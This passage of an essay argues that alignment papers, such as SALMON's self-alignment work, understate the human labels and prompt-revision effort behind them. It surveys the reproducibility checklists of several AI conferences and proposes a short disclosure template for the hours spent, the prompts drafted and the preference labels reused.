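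0.182p + 0.076p = 0.131, so p ≈ 0.51

About half of the "unsupervised" papers therefore seem to have depended on someone else's pretrained model.

This doesn't show that half of them relied on human labels. DINO learned from images without labels, while CLIP learned from images paired with text. The inspection also covers only reliance that authors stated. Lao deliberately names no offenders, so readers can't dispute particular cases.

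The finding applies well to alignment because the authors did disclose the pretrained model. They named it in the text but put "unsupervised" in the title. Similarly, Sun and colleagues described 320,000 existing preferences in their data section but put a zero in their comparison table. In both cases, the most visible part of the paper gave a different impression from the details. The argument is stronger for alignment because the crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF were judging the very qualities the assistant was meant to learn, while someone who photographs a tiger usually isn't trying to teach a model anything.

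Lao also proposes a checklist, most of which would work for alignment papers. It covers the pretrained models, how far authors retrained them, where the data came from and how they filtered it, and whether anyone tuned settings on the evaluation data. It also covers which variations the method treats as irrelevant. In vision, a method might ignore mirroring, which is harmless for most objects but can change the meaning of a road sign. SALMON's developers decided that the order of the two responses shouldn't matter. The checklist has no items for drafts, hours or outputs read, so an alignment paper would have to add them.

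Lao argues that if human choices are unavoidable, authors have more reason to state them. This is a reply to the objection that the distinction is meaningless because every method involves human choices. Lao's argument seems right, and it applies equally to RLHF.

### What conferences already ask

Machine learning researchers have worried for years about unreported tuning, mostly of numerical settings. *Show Your Work* (2019) argued that test scores alone can't establish which model is best. It proposed reporting the expected performance of the best model found within a given search budget, such as the number of settings tried.

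The same calculation applies to prompts. Suppose four drafts of a prompt score 50, 54, 56 and 60. A draft picked at random scores 55 on average, and the better of two random picks scores 57 on average (if the same draft can be picked twice). Reporting only the 60 leaves out the other three attempts. The calculation is only approximate here, because people learn from each draft before writing the next. Listing the scores in order would give readers more information.

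Several checklists cover this kind of search. ACL's *Reproducibility Checklist*, from a 2021 computational linguistics conference, calls for the exact number of training and evaluation runs. McGill University's *Machine Learning Paper Reproducibility Checklist* calls for that number and the method for choosing the best settings. AAAI's *Reproducibility Checklist*, for a 2023 AI conference, includes a question about how many values authors tried for each setting while developing the paper. IJCAI's *Reproducibility* page, for a 2026 AI conference, has almost the same question.

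Nothing in the wording of the AAAI and IJCAI questions about settings suggests that authors should report the number of prompt drafts, although a prompt is arguably a setting. The IJCAI form is also optional and has no item on prompts or on people's time.

ACL Rolling Review, a reviewing system for computational linguistics papers, asks about annotation protocols. The question suits RLHF teams that hired crowdworkers better than self-alignment teams, because a team that replaced crowdworkers with principles could reasonably answer that it doesn't apply.

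In *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering*, Korn, Metzger and colleagues (2026) reviewed 286 conference papers that used language models. About 70 percent printed at least some of their prompts word for word, but only 46.5 percent mentioned refining them. The researchers also surveyed people who review such papers. Of the 89 whose answers they analysed, 29 percent considered it essential for authors to describe how they refined their prompts, and another 52 percent considered it desirable.

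Korn and colleagues used a prompt to select papers for the review. They say they tested various prompts, and they print the one they chose, but they don't report how many they tried. Even researchers who study this problem left that number out, so many other omissions are probably due to habit rather than concealment.

### Burden, memory and honesty

Keeping a log takes little time. Schulhoff's 47 steps of prompt development took about 20 hours, so a minute of notes per step would have added 4 percent. Version control already records the date and the changed text, so the researcher only has to add how many responses they read and why they made the change. Korn and colleagues suggest that authors cut such details because of page limits, but a table can go in an appendix. NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, doesn't count its checklist towards the page limit.

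A bigger problem is that someone who worked on three projects in the spring can't reliably say in the autumn how many hours one list of principles took, so a figure such as "37 hours" would look more precise than it is. It is more honest to give a broad range: under 10 hours, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000, or over 1,000. Authors should also say whether the range comes from a log or from memory.

A range for the hours spent on prompt work is enough for many claims. The range matters most when the other method used a small set of labels. If those labels took 140 hours, 50 hours of prompt work would save effort, while 500 would add to it.

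Authors who report their annotation hours can also look worse than those who don't, but step 5 helps with this. If reviewers assume 1,000 hours whenever a paper gives no figure, a team that spent 300 hours benefits from reporting them.

That works only if reviewers apply it to everyone, which they are unlikely to do without instructions from the conference. NeurIPS, for example, enforces its checklist by rejecting papers that omit it. However, according to the instructions reprinted in *Metric-Fair Prompting* (2025), answering "no" to a question is generally not grounds for rejection. This protects authors who admit that they kept no log, but it also lets others avoid keeping one. Until conferences ask directly about prompt development, candid authors will probably be at a slight disadvantage.

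### A version that costs almost nothing

Authors who won't fill in the whole table could complete two sentences:

> For this project, people wrote __ items (__ words) and reused __ labels and __ prompts. They revised the text about __ times after reading about __ responses, which took between __ and __ hours.

Authors can write the first sentence using only files they already have. For the second, they need a running tally and a rough guess, and "unknown" is an acceptable answer. They should also save their first draft of the principles so they can test what the revisions achieved.

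Listing new and reused preference labels separately would have fixed the main problem in SALMON's comparison table. The entry for Dromedary-2 could have read "0 new, 320,000 reused", and the entry for LLaMA-2-Chat could have read "1,418,091 new, up to 1.5 million reused".
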